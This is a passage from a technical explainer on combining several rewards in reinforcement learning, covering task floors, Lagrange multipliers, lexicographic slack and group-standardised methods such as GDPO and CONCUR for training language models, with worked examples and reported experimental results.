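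Two components that are correlated across past responses may still both be needed. Concise answers may usually avoid repetition, but without a repetition criterion, a model trained to be concise could repeat one short phrase. Capping the sum of the two components keeps both criteria while limiting their total effect.

Labels can also misrepresent what the code rewards. In the flat functions that Qian and colleagues print, "consistency_bonus" can never give a reward, and "alternating_bonus" may reward repeated failed pick-ups, so a large sum under that label would not show that the robot alternated. In the flat salad function, "tomato_chopped" rewards certain moves while a tomato is on the chopping board, whatever else the robot has already chopped, and stops giving rewards once a chopped tomato exists.

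The same label can also mean different things in different functions. In one Rescue World function, "danger_zone_penalty" depends on the cell the robot is about to enter, while in another it depends on the cell the robot already occupies. The designer should therefore check each component against an independent count, such as completed alternations or steps spent in danger zones.

### Finding the component that crowds out the task

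Recording the return from each component separately helps to distinguish crowding out from other failures. The kitchen results from Qian and colleagues, split up as before, show why the total is not enough:

| Reward used in training | Task | Alternation | Stool avoidance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward alone | 31.59 | 4.10 | −23.38 | 12.31 |
| With generated flat reward | 30.80 | 7.67 | −35.20 | 3.27 |
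| With generated two-level reward | 27.24 | 14.19 | −3.75 | 37.68 |

The flat rewards produced the lowest total because of the stool score, and they lowered the robots' task reward by less than 1 point. The two-level rewards produced the highest total and lowered task reward the most, by about 4 points. The averages exclude candidates that failed the task, which removes the most severe cases of crowding out.

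To test whether one component causes a problem, a designer can remove it and retrain the agent, which is called an ablation. But removing one component at a time can miss overlaps. Suppose fetching an egg takes 15 more steps than fetching an apple, which lowers the reward by 1.5 points. Either the 8-point alternation bonus or the 2-point penalty is enough to make the egg the better choice, so removing only one would suggest that it had no effect. With both removed, the robot would fetch the apple. The designer should also remove related components as a group.

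A weight sweep tests a component at several strengths. If the designer has recorded component returns for known behaviours, they can calculate the totals for new weights with arithmetic alone. At the earlier fork, a penalty of w points per zone step gives the left route 26 − 2w points and the right route 20, so the best route switches from left to right when w passes 3. Raising the penalty from 0.5 to 2.5 would not change the best route, but raising it to 3.5 would. A sweep with widely spaced weights could miss where this change happens.

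MacGlashan and colleagues note that component values describe only the current policy, so recomputing the total with new weights does not predict what an agent would learn if retrained. The agent might find a route that is missing from the records, or learn to stay still. Designers therefore need to retrain at several weights, with several random seeds, and report task completion alongside each preference score. They also need to vary some weights together, because in Roy and colleagues' navigation experiments, penalties that worked alone often failed in combination.

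### Comparing a reward's ranking with a person's

Retraining for every set of weights is slow. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC) instead checks whether a reward ranks recorded runs in the same order as a person. The person watches pairs of runs and chooses the better one in each, and the designer calculates which run has the higher return. If P pairs agree and D disagree, then

TAC = (P − D) / √((P + D + Tᵣ)(P + D + Tₕ))

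where Tᵣ counts pairs that tie only under the reward and Tₕ counts pairs that tie only in the person's judgement. A score of 1 means complete agreement and −1 means complete disagreement. If 12 of 15 pairs agree and there are no ties, TAC is 9/15, or 0.6.

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this score helps people choose weights. Eleven reinforcement learning practitioners tuned eight reward weights for Lunar Lander to match the preferences of a domain expert, who prioritised touching down on the landing pad. After each change, all of them could see the returns for 15 pairs of video clips, and six also saw the TAC score. The researchers then trained agents on each participant's final reward and tested the agents in 125 runs.

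Agents trained on rewards from the group with TAC landed on the pad in 63% of runs on average, compared with 20% for the group without it. Muslimani and colleagues report that the difference was statistically significant, but the groups were small and the standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Participants with TAC reported about 30% less mental workload. They still adjusted the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for participants without TAC.

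To reduce this work, Muslimani and colleagues trained reward models directly on a smooth version of TAC. Each pair's training score depends on the difference in return between the preferred and rejected runs, but the score is capped so that no single pair dominates, which limits the damage from mistaken human labels. In Lunar Lander and two other simulated control tasks, the resulting rewards matched or outperformed those trained with the usual cross-entropy loss. In the racing game *Gran Turismo 7*, they captured different driving styles better.

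A high TAC score shows that the reward agrees with people's preferences only on the runs they compared. The reward that lets the robot score more by waiting than by crossing 8 danger cells could still get a TAC of 1 if people compared only clips of successful deliveries. To detect crowding out, the designer should also ask people to compare completed tasks with runs in which the agent stands still, ends the run early or collects the same bonus repeatedly.

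## Requiring a minimum level of task performance

When a preference reward crowds out the task, the obvious repair is to lower its weight. But some compromises, such as the 8-step delivery route in the first section, are out of reach for any weight. Suppose a designer can choose among three deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state:

| Policy | Task return | Preference return |
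|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 6 | 3 |
| C | 0 | 10 |

With a weight of w on the preference reward, the totals are 10 for A, 6 + 3w for B and 10w for C. B beats A only if w is more than 4/3, and it beats C only if w is less than 6/7, so no weight gives B the highest total. A task floor of 6 does select B, because the floor rules out C and B has a higher preference return than A.

### A floor on the average or on each run

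If the floor applies only to average task return, a policy can meet it and still fail some runs completely. For example, a policy could choose at random at the start of each run, following A 60% of the time and C 40% of the time. Its average task return is 6 and its average preference return is 4, so it meets the floor and outscores B, but it fails the task completely whenever it follows C. That may be acceptable for a character in a video game, but not for a robot that delivers medical supplies.

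The designer has to state whether the floor applies to the average across runs or to each run. If chance affects the outcome, there may be no policy that meets the floor every time, so requiring the policy to meet it in, say, 95% of runs is more realistic.

A floor on each run also makes it possible to select B with a weighted sum. Suppose the designer replaces the task return with a penalty of λ for every run that ends below 6. The totals become 0 for A, 3 for B and 10 − λ for C, so B is best whenever λ is more than 7. Gated rewards, covered in the next section, use a similar threshold.

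### Constraints in two directions

A constrained Markov decision process adds limits to the usual problem of maximising a return. Let J_r(π) be the expected task return of policy π, J_p(π) its expected preference return, and J_k(π) its expected total of some cost k, such as steps in a danger zone. The designer can protect the behaviour and maximise the task:

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_k(π) ≤ d_k for every cost k

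or protect the task and maximise the preference:

maximise J_p(π) subject to J_r(π) ≥ f

where d_k is the limit on cost k and f is the task floor. In Rescue World, the designer could ask for as many deliveries as possible with at most two steps in danger zones, or for as few danger steps as possible with at least three deliveries. If the two goals conflict, the task suffers under the first formulation and the preference under the second.

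An agent has no incentive to exceed the required minimum. With a floor of three deliveries, the robot will leave the fourth supply behind if fetching it means crossing a zone. A designer who wants all four delivered has to set the floor at four, or keep some task reward in the objective as well.

Roy and colleagues note that an ordinary Markov decision process always has an optimal deterministic policy, but the best policy for a constrained problem may have to randomise. The mixture of A and C is one such policy.

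### Training with a multiplier

Most constrained methods turn the floor into a weight that changes during training. They combine the two returns in a function called the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_p(π) + λ(J_r(π) − f)

The weight λ, called the multiplier, is never negative. Training then goes through these steps:

1. Start with a small multiplier.
2. Train the policy for a while on the preference reward plus λ times the task reward.
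3. Measure the average task return in recent runs.
4. Replace λ with λ − η(J_r − f), or with zero if the result is negative. The step size η controls how fast the multiplier changes.
5. Repeat from step 2.

The multiplier rises while the policy's task performance is below the required minimum and falls while it is above. If the constraint is instead an upper limit on a cost, the multiplier weights a penalty and rises while the cost exceeds the limit. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same alternation between improving the policy and adjusting the multiplier.

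The three policies show how this can go wrong. Suppose the floor is 6, η is 0.1, the multiplier starts at 0.1, and the algorithm finds the best deterministic policy in every round:

| Round | Multiplier | Best policy | Task return | Next multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | C | 0 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.7 | C | 0 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 1.3 | A | 10 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.9 | C | 0 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 1.5 | A | 10 | 1.1 |
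| 6 | 1.1 | A | 10 | 0.7 |

From here the sequence repeats from round 2. In each cycle, A is best three times and C twice, so the average task return is exactly 6. But B is never best, because the objective in each round is still a weighted sum. If the designer stops after round 4 and keeps the latest policy, the agent does none of the task.

This result is consistent with the theory. *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (2026) notes that strong duality holds under Slater-type conditions, which roughly require that some policy meets every limit with room to spare. Strong duality means that the multiplier problem and the constrained problem have the same best value, which in the example is the random mixture's 4 points, not B's 3. A smaller step size would make the multiplier swing less, but deterministic policies would still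 jump between A and C. A designer who needs a single dependable policy should test saved policies against the floor, because the last one may not meet it.

In real training, the policy needs many updates to respond to a new multiplier. The multiplier keeps changing during this delay, so it often overshoots. Roy and colleagues update their policy every 200 environment steps but their multipliers only every 2,000, using just the latest 2,000 steps of data. In preliminary experiments, frequent multiplier updates based on older data caused significant overshoot. The delay also means that a multiplier corrects violations only after they happen, so the method does not keep an agent safe while it learns.

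If no policy can meet all the limits, the multipliers never settle. Suppose the designer asks for one delivery and no danger steps on a map where every route crosses a danger zone. The multiplier on danger steps rises while the robot delivers, and the multiplier on the delivery rises while it waits. Neither ever falls, so the rewards keep growing as the robot switches between delivering and waiting. A task floor that is too high on its own is less harmful. With a floor of 12, the multiplier in the three-policy example would rise until A won every round, which amounts to ordinary training on the task.

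### A simpler rule for adjusting the weight

Microsoft Research's *Designer-centered reinforcement learning* describes a way to set a task floor without a multiplier. A game character has to walk around two walls to a goal, and the designer wants it to keep away from the walls, as a human player would. The character first learns the task alone. A style reward for keeping away from the walls is then added, with full weight at the level of task performance the character has already reached. The weight falls linearly to zero as performance drops to the floor.

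The experimenters tried five floors on the task reward, between 150 and 110 points, starting from a character that scored about 150. Each time, the task reward fell to about the floor and stayed there. The lower the floor, the further the character kept from the walls. With the floor at 150, the character could not give up any task reward, and its path barely changed.

The weight depends only on current performance, so past failures do not build up as they do in a multiplier. The floor can also be easy to interpret. For example, if the character loses 1 point per second, a floor of −15 requires it to reach the goal within 15 seconds.

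Microsoft Research also reports that potential-based shaping made it easier to combine the style and task rewards. Shaping in the exact potential-based form could not have made a longer path optimal. If the floor experiments used potential-based shaping, the new behaviour must have arisen because the shaping departed from the exact form or because training had not reached the optimal policy.

### Direct behaviour specification

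Ubisoft's navigation agents, which failed under all 343 combinations of three penalty weights, are also the test case for a constrained method. The designer states how often each behaviour may occur, rather than choosing weights.

Each cost is an indicator, equal to 1 on steps where the behaviour occurs and 0 otherwise. Its average is the share of steps with that behaviour, so "in lava for at most 1% of steps" becomes a limit of 0.01. With other kinds of cost, designers may need a trial run to find sensible limits. Roy and colleagues cite earlier work that first trained an agent without constraints for this purpose.

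A robot can also lower the share of steps it spends in danger by adding safe steps, without reducing the number of danger steps. If it spends 2 of 4 steps in a danger zone, its rate is 50%, but if it then stands in a safe cell for 16 steps, the rate drops to 10%. Where the number of danger steps matters, the designer should limit the count per run instead.

Roy and colleagues also normalise the multipliers so that they and the weight on the main reward always add up to 1. One constraint can still dominate training, but no weight can grow without bound. To test this, they gave an agent an impossible constraint, never to touch the ground, and replaced it with a feasible limit after 7.5 million steps. Training stayed stable with normalised multipliers, whereas with ordinary ones the agent's value estimates diverged and its performance collapsed.

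Normalisation creates a new problem, because the constraints can take almost all the weight away from the task. Roy and colleagues tested this with five constraints at once, on lava, speed, energy, time off the ground and looking away from a marker. The agent had handled each constraint on its own, but with all five it met the constraints and failed the navigation task entirely. It had settled on a trivial behaviour that it could hardly leave without breaking a constraint.

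Roy and colleagues solve this by requiring the agent to reach its goal in at least 99% of runs. Success is rare early in training, so a reward for success alone gives little guidance. The main reward also gives small amounts for progress towards the goal, so they multiply it by its own weight or by the multiplier on the success requirement, whichever is larger. If the main reward's weight has shrunk to 0.1 and the success multiplier is 0.3, the main reward counts at 0.3. They call this a bootstrap constraint. Once the agent exceeds the required success rate, the success multiplier falls and the extra weight fades.

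With the success floor alone, the agent learned to reach the goal and meet all five limits. The bootstrap version learned the task much faster. These results are averages over five seeds. The method also worked with four limits and an 80% success floor on a larger map with buildings and uneven terrain, where the agent needed up to 50 million steps.

The comparison with the penalty search favours constraints but is not quite even, because the agents with five limits trained for 10 million steps, while each agent in the search trained for 3 million. Still, the search had only three requirements to meet, and it failed after about a billion steps in total.

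### Using another policy as the floor

A designer may not know what task return is achievable, and so may not know what minimum to require. Some methods train a second policy and use its task return as the minimum.

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, propose this for exploration bonuses. Their method, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), trains one policy on the task reward and another on the task reward plus the bonus. The constraint is that the second must earn as much task reward as the best possible task policy. That best return is unknown, so the task-only policy serves as an estimate. The second policy learns from

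(1 + α) × task reward + bonus

and the multiplier α rises when this policy does worse on the task than the task-only policy. The method alternates between training the two policies and switches when the current one stops improving, because switching at every update hurt performance.

Chen and colleagues report consistent gains across 61 Atari games. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an exploration bonus helps, and *James Bond*, where it hurts performance, EIPO matched whichever of the two simpler methods did better.

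An exploration bonus is supposed to leave the final policy unchanged, so requiring the best possible task return makes sense. With a preference reward, the same requirement would let preferences only break ties among task-optimal policies, so the delivery robot could not take its 10-step detour.

*Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, by Lee and colleagues, introduces Heuristic-Enhanced Policy Optimization (HEPO), which instead uses a policy trained only on a heuristic reward as its reference. Robot designers often write heuristic rewards with many terms to guide learning, because the task reward alone may be too rare to learn from. HEPO trains the main policy to maximise the sum of task and heuristic rewards while doing at least as well on the task as the reference. Each policy collects half the data, and both learn from all of it. The estimated difference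 in their task performance is noisy, so HEPO updates α with the median of the last eight estimates.

Lee and colleagues tested HEPO on 29 simulated robot tasks, using the carefully engineered heuristic rewards from two benchmarks and five seeds per task. HEPO had a 62% probability of doing better than a policy trained on the heuristic alone, a modest but statistically significant advantage. None of the other methods, which included EIPO, potential-based shaping and a plain sum of the two rewards, beat the heuristic policy.

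Lee and colleagues take the shaping result as evidence that the guarantee that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged rarely holds in practice. But the result may only reflect slow learning, because they used the heuristic reward itself as the potential, and a reward that guides an agent well may be a poor estimate of future return.

For badly designed heuristics, they asked twelve graduate students to write rewards for a robot arm that opens a cabinet. The students trained policies, watched the results and revised their code within a short time. Some of the final rewards had poorly chosen weights, and two had the wrong sign on a distance term and rewarded the arm for moving away from the cabinet. The table shows average scores over the middle half of the runs, where 1 is the performance of a policy trained on the benchmark's own heuristic:

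| Training method | Score with the students' rewards | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Heuristic reward alone | 0.44 | 0.37 to 0.52 |
| Potential-based shaping | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.00 |
| HEPO | 0.94 | 0.85 to 1.03 |

HEPO did significantly better than training on the heuristic alone for 9 of the 12 rewards. But HEPO also trains on the task reward, which the heuristic-only policy does not, so part of the gain may come from this extra information. Training on a plain sum of the students' rewards and the task reward would have separated this effect from that of HEPO's method, but the comparison does not include it. The quality of the heuristic still mattered, since HEPO's score for each reward correlated strongly with the heuristic-only score (0.9).

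HEPO is not guaranteed to converge to the best policy. Lee and colleagues also warn that training two policies may need too much memory for large language models.

HEPO has a further limit when the added reward expresses a preference instead of guiding the agent toward the task. If the delivery robot's reference policy learned only from the danger-zone penalty, it would not learn to pick anything up. It would score −50 on the task in a 50-step run, which almost any policy can match. The multiplier would then stay at zero, so HEPO would train on an ordinary sum of task and preference rewards. Adding a preference reward therefore requires a reference policy that performs the task and a limit on how much task return the agent may give up.

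### Lexicographic order and slack

Lexicographic reinforcement learning ranks the rewards by priority. The agent first maximises the task reward, then maximises the preference reward without losing any task return, and treats any lower-priority rewards the same way. Slack is the amount of return the agent is allowed to lose at a higher priority to improve a lower one. In the three-policy example, the best task return is 10, so only A qualifies without slack. A slack of 4 lowers the minimum task return to 6, which makes B the best deterministic choice.

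Slack can be a fixed number of points or a share of the best return. *Lexicographically Ordered Multi-Objective Clustering* (Galhotra, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2019) uses the second form for grouping data, defining slack as the permitted relative deviation from the best value of the higher-priority objective. The same definition works in Rescue World, where robots trained on the task alone average about 79 points, so a 10% slack would allow about 8 extra steps per run. A share doesn't work if the best return is negative. If the best return is −20, 90% of it is −18, which no policy can reach.

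*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a training method based on multipliers. The policy first learns the top-priority reward. It then learns the next reward at a slower rate, while a constraint keeps its performance on the first within a small tolerance. This tolerance shrinks during training because its purpose is to give the algorithm room to adjust the policy. A tolerance meant to let the policy take a detour would have to remain after training.

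The effect of slack also depends on whether it applies to the whole run or to each decision. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that fixed and relative slack can both make an agent fail to reach its goal. This could happen to a robot that is 10 steps from the delivery point and has no time limit. Delivering without waiting is worth 20 points, and waiting one step first is worth 19. If every decision has a slack of 1 point, or of 5%, the robot may wait. Waiting leaves it in the same state, so it may keep waiting and never deliver. A slack of 1 point for the whole run would allow it to wait only once.

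The floor also depends on how well the first stage of training went. If the algorithm finds a policy that earns 8 points when 10 are possible, a slack of 4 sets the floor at 4 instead of 6.

### Constrained training on groups of samples

*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) applies multipliers to Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for training language models that the next section explains. GRPO samples several responses to the same prompt. The advantage of each response is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.

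With several rewards, the order of these operations matters. If the designer combines the rewards first and standardises the total, each component's effective weight becomes

multiplier × (standard deviation of the component) / (standard deviation of the total)

Suppose 8 of 16 responses are correct and 1 breaks a formatting rule. The standard deviation is 0.5 for correctness and about 0.24 for the rule, so with equal multipliers, correctness has about twice as much influence. Raising one multiplier also changes the standard deviation of the total reward, which changes the effective weight of every other component.

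The distortion is greatest when one component does not vary. If no run in a group reaches the goal, the total varies only because of the penalties. Dividing by the standard deviation then scales even a tiny penalty up to full strength. To avoid this, Girgis and colleagues standardise each component separately, then combine the results with the multipliers. They claim that this makes training more stable, but not that it preserves the original constrained objective exactly.

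They compared the two orders in a small grid with lava and a battery that runs down, with limits of 1% each on entering lava and on low charge. When the rewards were combined before standardisation, violations dropped almost to zero early in training and stayed there, even though the multipliers were small. When the rewards were standardised separately, training varied less between the five seeds, and the agents let the violation rates rise towards 1% to make progress on the task.

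A driving experiment used a 3-billion-parameter model that plans four seconds of movement, with limits on collisions, leaving the road and driving in the wrong direction. On real scenes, the overall driving score was 0.774 when each reward was standardised separately, 0.743 when the rewards were combined before standardisation, and 0.651 before reinforcement learning. The best fixed weights gave 0.623. Training directly on the driving score, which any serious violation sets to zero, gave 0.612. The constraints reduced the score for progress along the route from 0.836 to 0.796. The model stayed on the road in 92.8% of these scenes, below the 99% target.

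In an experiment on grade-school maths problems, the model's main reward was for short responses, but it had to reach a minimum rate of correct answers and valid formatting. Girgis and colleagues set a lower minimum for correctness for smaller models, since a model can't meet a minimum beyond its ability. The table gives correctness on test problems and average response length in tokens, which are words or parts of words. GDPO also standardises rewards separately but does not adjust multipliers, and PPO-Lagrangian uses multipliers with a learned value network.

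| Model size | Correctness floor in training | Constrained GRPO, separate | Constrained GRPO, combined first | GDPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 75% | 71.2%, 293 tokens | 64.0%, 247 tokens | 62.9%, 297 tokens | 60.4%, 347 tokens |
| 3 billion | 90% | 80.2%, 350 tokens | 75.1%, 335 tokens | 77.0%, 330 tokens | 64.2%, 753 tokens |
| 7 billion | 95% | 88.7%, 257 tokens | 73.1%, 120 tokens | 76.8%, 127 tokens | 89.1%, 328 tokens |

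With the largest model, GDPO produced responses half as long as those from the separate version of constrained GRPO, but its accuracy was 12 percentage points lower. The table includes no model trained for correctness alone, so it does not show how much the reward for brevity still reduced accuracy.

Girgis and colleagues say that the models met their floors on the training problems and describe the change on test problems as small. For the 3-billion-parameter model, however, correctness was almost 10 points below the floor even with separate standardisation. A multiplier responds only to performance on the problems used to measure it, so a designer who needs 90% in use should set a higher floor in training and check the result on new problems. But the floor cannot be far above what the model can achieve. Girgis and colleagues warn that one infeasible constraint can stall progress on all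 the others, and suggest raising the thresholds gradually during training.

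## Balancing several rewards in language-model training

Constrained training needs a threshold for every requirement. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) note in *GDPO* that people who train language models on several rewards usually just add them together. The task's priority then depends on how the training algorithm turns scores into updates.

### Group-relative training

A language model writes one token at a time, so its actions are tokens and its state is the prompt plus the text so far. The reward usually arrives only when the response is complete. GRPO samples a group of responses to one prompt, typically 4 to 16, and a program or another model scores them. As in the constrained version, each response's advantage is its standardised score. The algorithm then makes a response's tokens more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. It also limits how far one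 update can change the probabilities.

If two of four answers are correct and the reward is 1 for a correct answer, each correct answer has an advantage of 0.87 and each wrong one −0.87. (These figures and those below use the sample standard deviation, which divides by the number of responses minus one.) Older methods train a second network to predict the expected score. GRPO avoids training that network by using the group's average instead.

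If all four answers are correct, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the group. *PAPO* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on maths problems and found that the share of samples with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69% during training.

### How adding rewards first hides differences

Suppose each response can earn 1 point for a correct answer and 1 point for the right format. Liu and colleagues, most of them at the chip company NVIDIA, show what happens in a group of two responses when GRPO adds these points before standardising:

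| Total points of the two responses | Advantages under GRPO | Advantages under GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1.41 and 1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |

When GRPO compares two responses, it treats one that beats the other on both rewards the same as one that beats it on only one. Liu and colleagues' method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), standardises each reward within the group before adding the results, with optional weights. It then standardises the sum over the whole batch of prompts so that the advantages don't grow with the number of rewards. Constrained GRPO also standardises its components separately.

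*BalCapRL* (2026), which applies reinforcement learning to image captions, gives a short, general proof that if GRPO adds the rewards before computing advantages, a response's advantage depends on its own rewards only through their weighted sum. If correctness and brevity each earn 1 point, GRPO therefore treats a correct answer that is too long the same as a wrong answer that is short, because both total 1 point.

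GDPO can distinguish a correct but long answer from a wrong but short one, but it does not always favour the correct one. In a group of eight with two correct answers and four short ones, a correct but long answer gets 1.62 − 0.94 = 0.68, and a wrong but short answer gets −0.54 + 0.94 = 0.40. With four correct answers and two short ones, the wrong but short answer gets 0.68 and the correct but long one gets 0.40. Standardising gives more credit for whichever quality is rarer in the group, regardless of which matters more to the designer.

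Some differences between responses also still disappear under GDPO. Liu and colleagues give an example with three responses, in which two earn only the first reward and the third earns only the second. They expect GDPO to give these responses non-zero advantages. However, each response's scores for the two rewards are non-zero but exact opposites, so with equal weights they add up to zero.

*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) argues that conflicting preferences can still interfere with each other in GDPO, much as they do in a weighted sum, because GDPO combines the rewards before it updates the model. *CorrGRPO* (2026) replaces GDPO's last step with one that accounts for correlations between rewards, but claims only that the two methods are compatible, not that combining them is always better.

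### Tool calls and length-limited maths

Liu and colleagues first tested GDPO on tool calling, where a model must name the right function, fill in its parameters and put everything in a fixed format. The correctness reward ranges from −3 to 3 and the format reward is 0 or 1. They trained two small Qwen2.5 models on 4,000 examples for 100 steps, five times per method, and tested them on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard:

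| Model and training | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, before training | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| GRPO without division by the standard deviation | 29.26% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |
| 3 billion parameters, before training | 31.90% | 58.37% |
| GRPO | 39.20% | 81.64% |
| GDPO | 40.87% | 82.23% |

GDPO's advantage is modest, and smaller for the larger model. Leaving out the division would also distinguish rewards of 0 and 1 from rewards of 0 and 2 in the earlier example, but models trained that way never learned the format. The correctness reward has six times the range of the format reward, so the format reward may have had too little influence without rescaling.

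In the maths experiment, a response earned 1 point for a correct answer and 1 point for staying within 4,000 tokens. Liu and colleagues trained three models for 500 steps on 40,000 competition problems, with 16 responses per problem. The table shows results on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition. Before training, the models exceeded the limit more often on this test than on any of the other four. Each cell gives accuracy, then the share of responses over the limit.

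| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8%, 91.5% | 23.1%, 10.8% | 29.4%, 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4%, 85.6% | 50.2%, 2.1% | 53.1%, 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7%, 71.3% | 54.6%, 2.5% | 56.9%, 0.1% |

GDPO did better than GRPO on both measures, but every model was less accurate on AIME after training with either method. Results on the other tests mostly improved. For example, the smallest model's accuracy on the AMC, another school competition, rose from 62.0% to 69.0% with GDPO. None of these runs used the correctness reward alone, so the length limit's total effect on accuracy is unknown.

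The training curves show how the length reward crowded out correctness. Writing less is easier than solving harder problems, and with both methods the smallest model earned almost the maximum length reward within about 100 steps, while its correctness reward fell. The correctness reward later recovered with GDPO, but with GRPO it began to fall again after about 400 steps.

In the tool-calling experiment in *SAW* (2026), correctness instead levelled off early, while the format reward was still changing. *SAW* therefore adjusts each reward's weight during training according to how much that reward's scores still vary.

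### Lowering the weight and adding a gate

When Liu and colleagues tried the obvious way to protect accuracy, giving the length reward a lower weight, the 7-billion-parameter model clearly started to write longer answers only at a weight of 0.25. At weights of 0.75 and 0.5, the share of AIME responses over the limit changed by at most 1.3 percentage points, and not always in the expected direction.

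It worked better to give the model the length point only if its answer was also correct, so that it could no longer earn points with short wrong answers. With GDPO, this gate raised AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the model's starting level, but the share of responses over the length limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. With GRPO, accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3%, but 29.2% of responses were then too long. Lowering the length weight also had a steadier effect with the gate.

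Liu and colleagues then trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on programming problems, with a reward for the share of tests passed and a gated length reward. In some runs they added a third reward for code that runs without errors. With GDPO, this third reward cut the share of programs with errors on CodeContests from 13.2% to 2.5%, while the pass rate barely changed (65.8% and 65.6%). On TACO, another problem set, the pass rate fell from 48.4% to 45.1%. Adding a reward can therefore reduce task performance even when it seems closely related to the task.

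*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from training runs, is more negative about GDPO. None of the four variants in its logs beat a simpler method that gated the extra rewards behind correctness and combined all the rewards into one score. It attributes this to separate standardisation, which it says diluted the correctness signal. But one of the four runs was unstable or crashed and another ran out of memory, so the logs are weak evidence about the method itself.

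### The responses that a gate does not protect

A gate limits what a failing response can earn. It has no effect on responses that pass. Leng, Si and colleagues (2026), in *CONCUR*, study what happens among those. In their setup, the task reward p and the preference score s both lie between 0 and 1. The gated reward is

min(s, p) if p is below ½, and s otherwise.

Suppose the task is to write a program and p is the share of tests it passes. The length score is 1 up to a reference length, then falls gradually, reaching 0 at twice that length. A program that passes 60% of the tests within the reference length scores 0.6 + 1 = 1.6 points. A program that passes every test but is twice as long scores 1 + 0 = 1 point. Both programs pass the gate, so it doesn't stop the worse one from scoring higher.

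The second problem appears when all the responses in a group have the maximum task reward. The task reward cannot separate them, so the preference rewards alone determine which responses the model learns from. Standardisation then gives even tiny differences in these rewards as much effect on training as large ones.

Leng and colleagues work through an example with eight responses to a maths problem, all correct. Seven have the same length score, and the eighth has a score that is lower by 0.01. With their length reward, that could be an answer of 1,100 tokens where the reference is 1,000 and the others stay within it. The calculation for the eighth response is:

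- its distance below the group's average is 7/8 × 0.01 = 0.00875
- the standard deviation is 0.01/√8 ≈ 0.00354
- its standardised length score is −0.00875/0.00354 ≈ −2.47

Every answer is correct, so correctness adds nothing and the summed score is also −2.47. The size of the difference cancels out, so the result would be the same if the length score were lower by 0.5.

Another group has four correct answers, all with a full length score, and four wrong ones. The gate gives the wrong answers a length score of 0, so both rewards are 1 for the correct answers and 0 for the wrong ones. A wrong answer gets −0.94 from each reward, or −1.87 in total. Training therefore pushes the model harder away from a correct answer that is 10% too long than from a wrong one.

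The comparison depends on the group. A single wrong answer among seven correct ones with full length scores would get −4.95. But groups with only correct answers are common enough to matter. They made up 16% of the maths groups in the update near the end of GDPO training of Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model.

### Making preference scores follow the task order

CONCUR changes the standardised preference scores before adding them to the task's. It looks for the closest scores that meet two conditions. A response with a higher task reward may not have a lower preference score, and responses with the maximum task reward must all have the same one. The calculation has two steps:

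1. Replace the preference scores of all responses at the maximum task reward with their average.
2. Sort the responses by task reward. Wherever a response has a lower preference score than one with a lower task reward, pool neighbouring responses and give each the pool's average, until no contradictions remain.

Take four programs that pass 60%, 80%, 100% and 100% of their tests, with length scores of 0.6, 0.2, 1.0 and 0.6:

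| Tests passed | Standardised task score | Standardised length score | GDPO total | Length score after CONCUR | CONCUR total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −1.31 | 0.00 | −1.31 | −0.61 | −1.92 |
| 80% | −0.26 | −1.22 | −1.49 | −0.61 | −0.87 |
| 100% | 0.78 | 1.22 | 2.01 | 0.61 | 1.40 |
| 100% | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 1.40 |

In an example with four programs, two pass every test, one passes 80% and one passes 60%. GDPO ranks the 60% program above the 80% program. CONCUR restores the task's order in two steps. It first averages the length scores of the two perfect programs, then pools the scores of the other two. It does not standardise the new scores again, because that would magnify any small differences that remain.

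If every preference reward is gated and has a positive weight, the total reward never ranks two responses from the same group in the opposite order from the task reward. An ungated reward can still reverse that order. The guarantee covers only the scores, so an update may not improve the model's average task performance.

For a task with only right and wrong answers, the second step changes nothing, because the gate has already ranked wrong answers lowest. The first step removes every length difference among correct answers. Only a bonus for being correct remains, and it multiplies the task's own scores by a factor between 1 and 2. If every answer in a group is correct, all scores are 0. CONCUR therefore protects maths accuracy by no longer rewarding a correct answer for being shorter than another correct answer.

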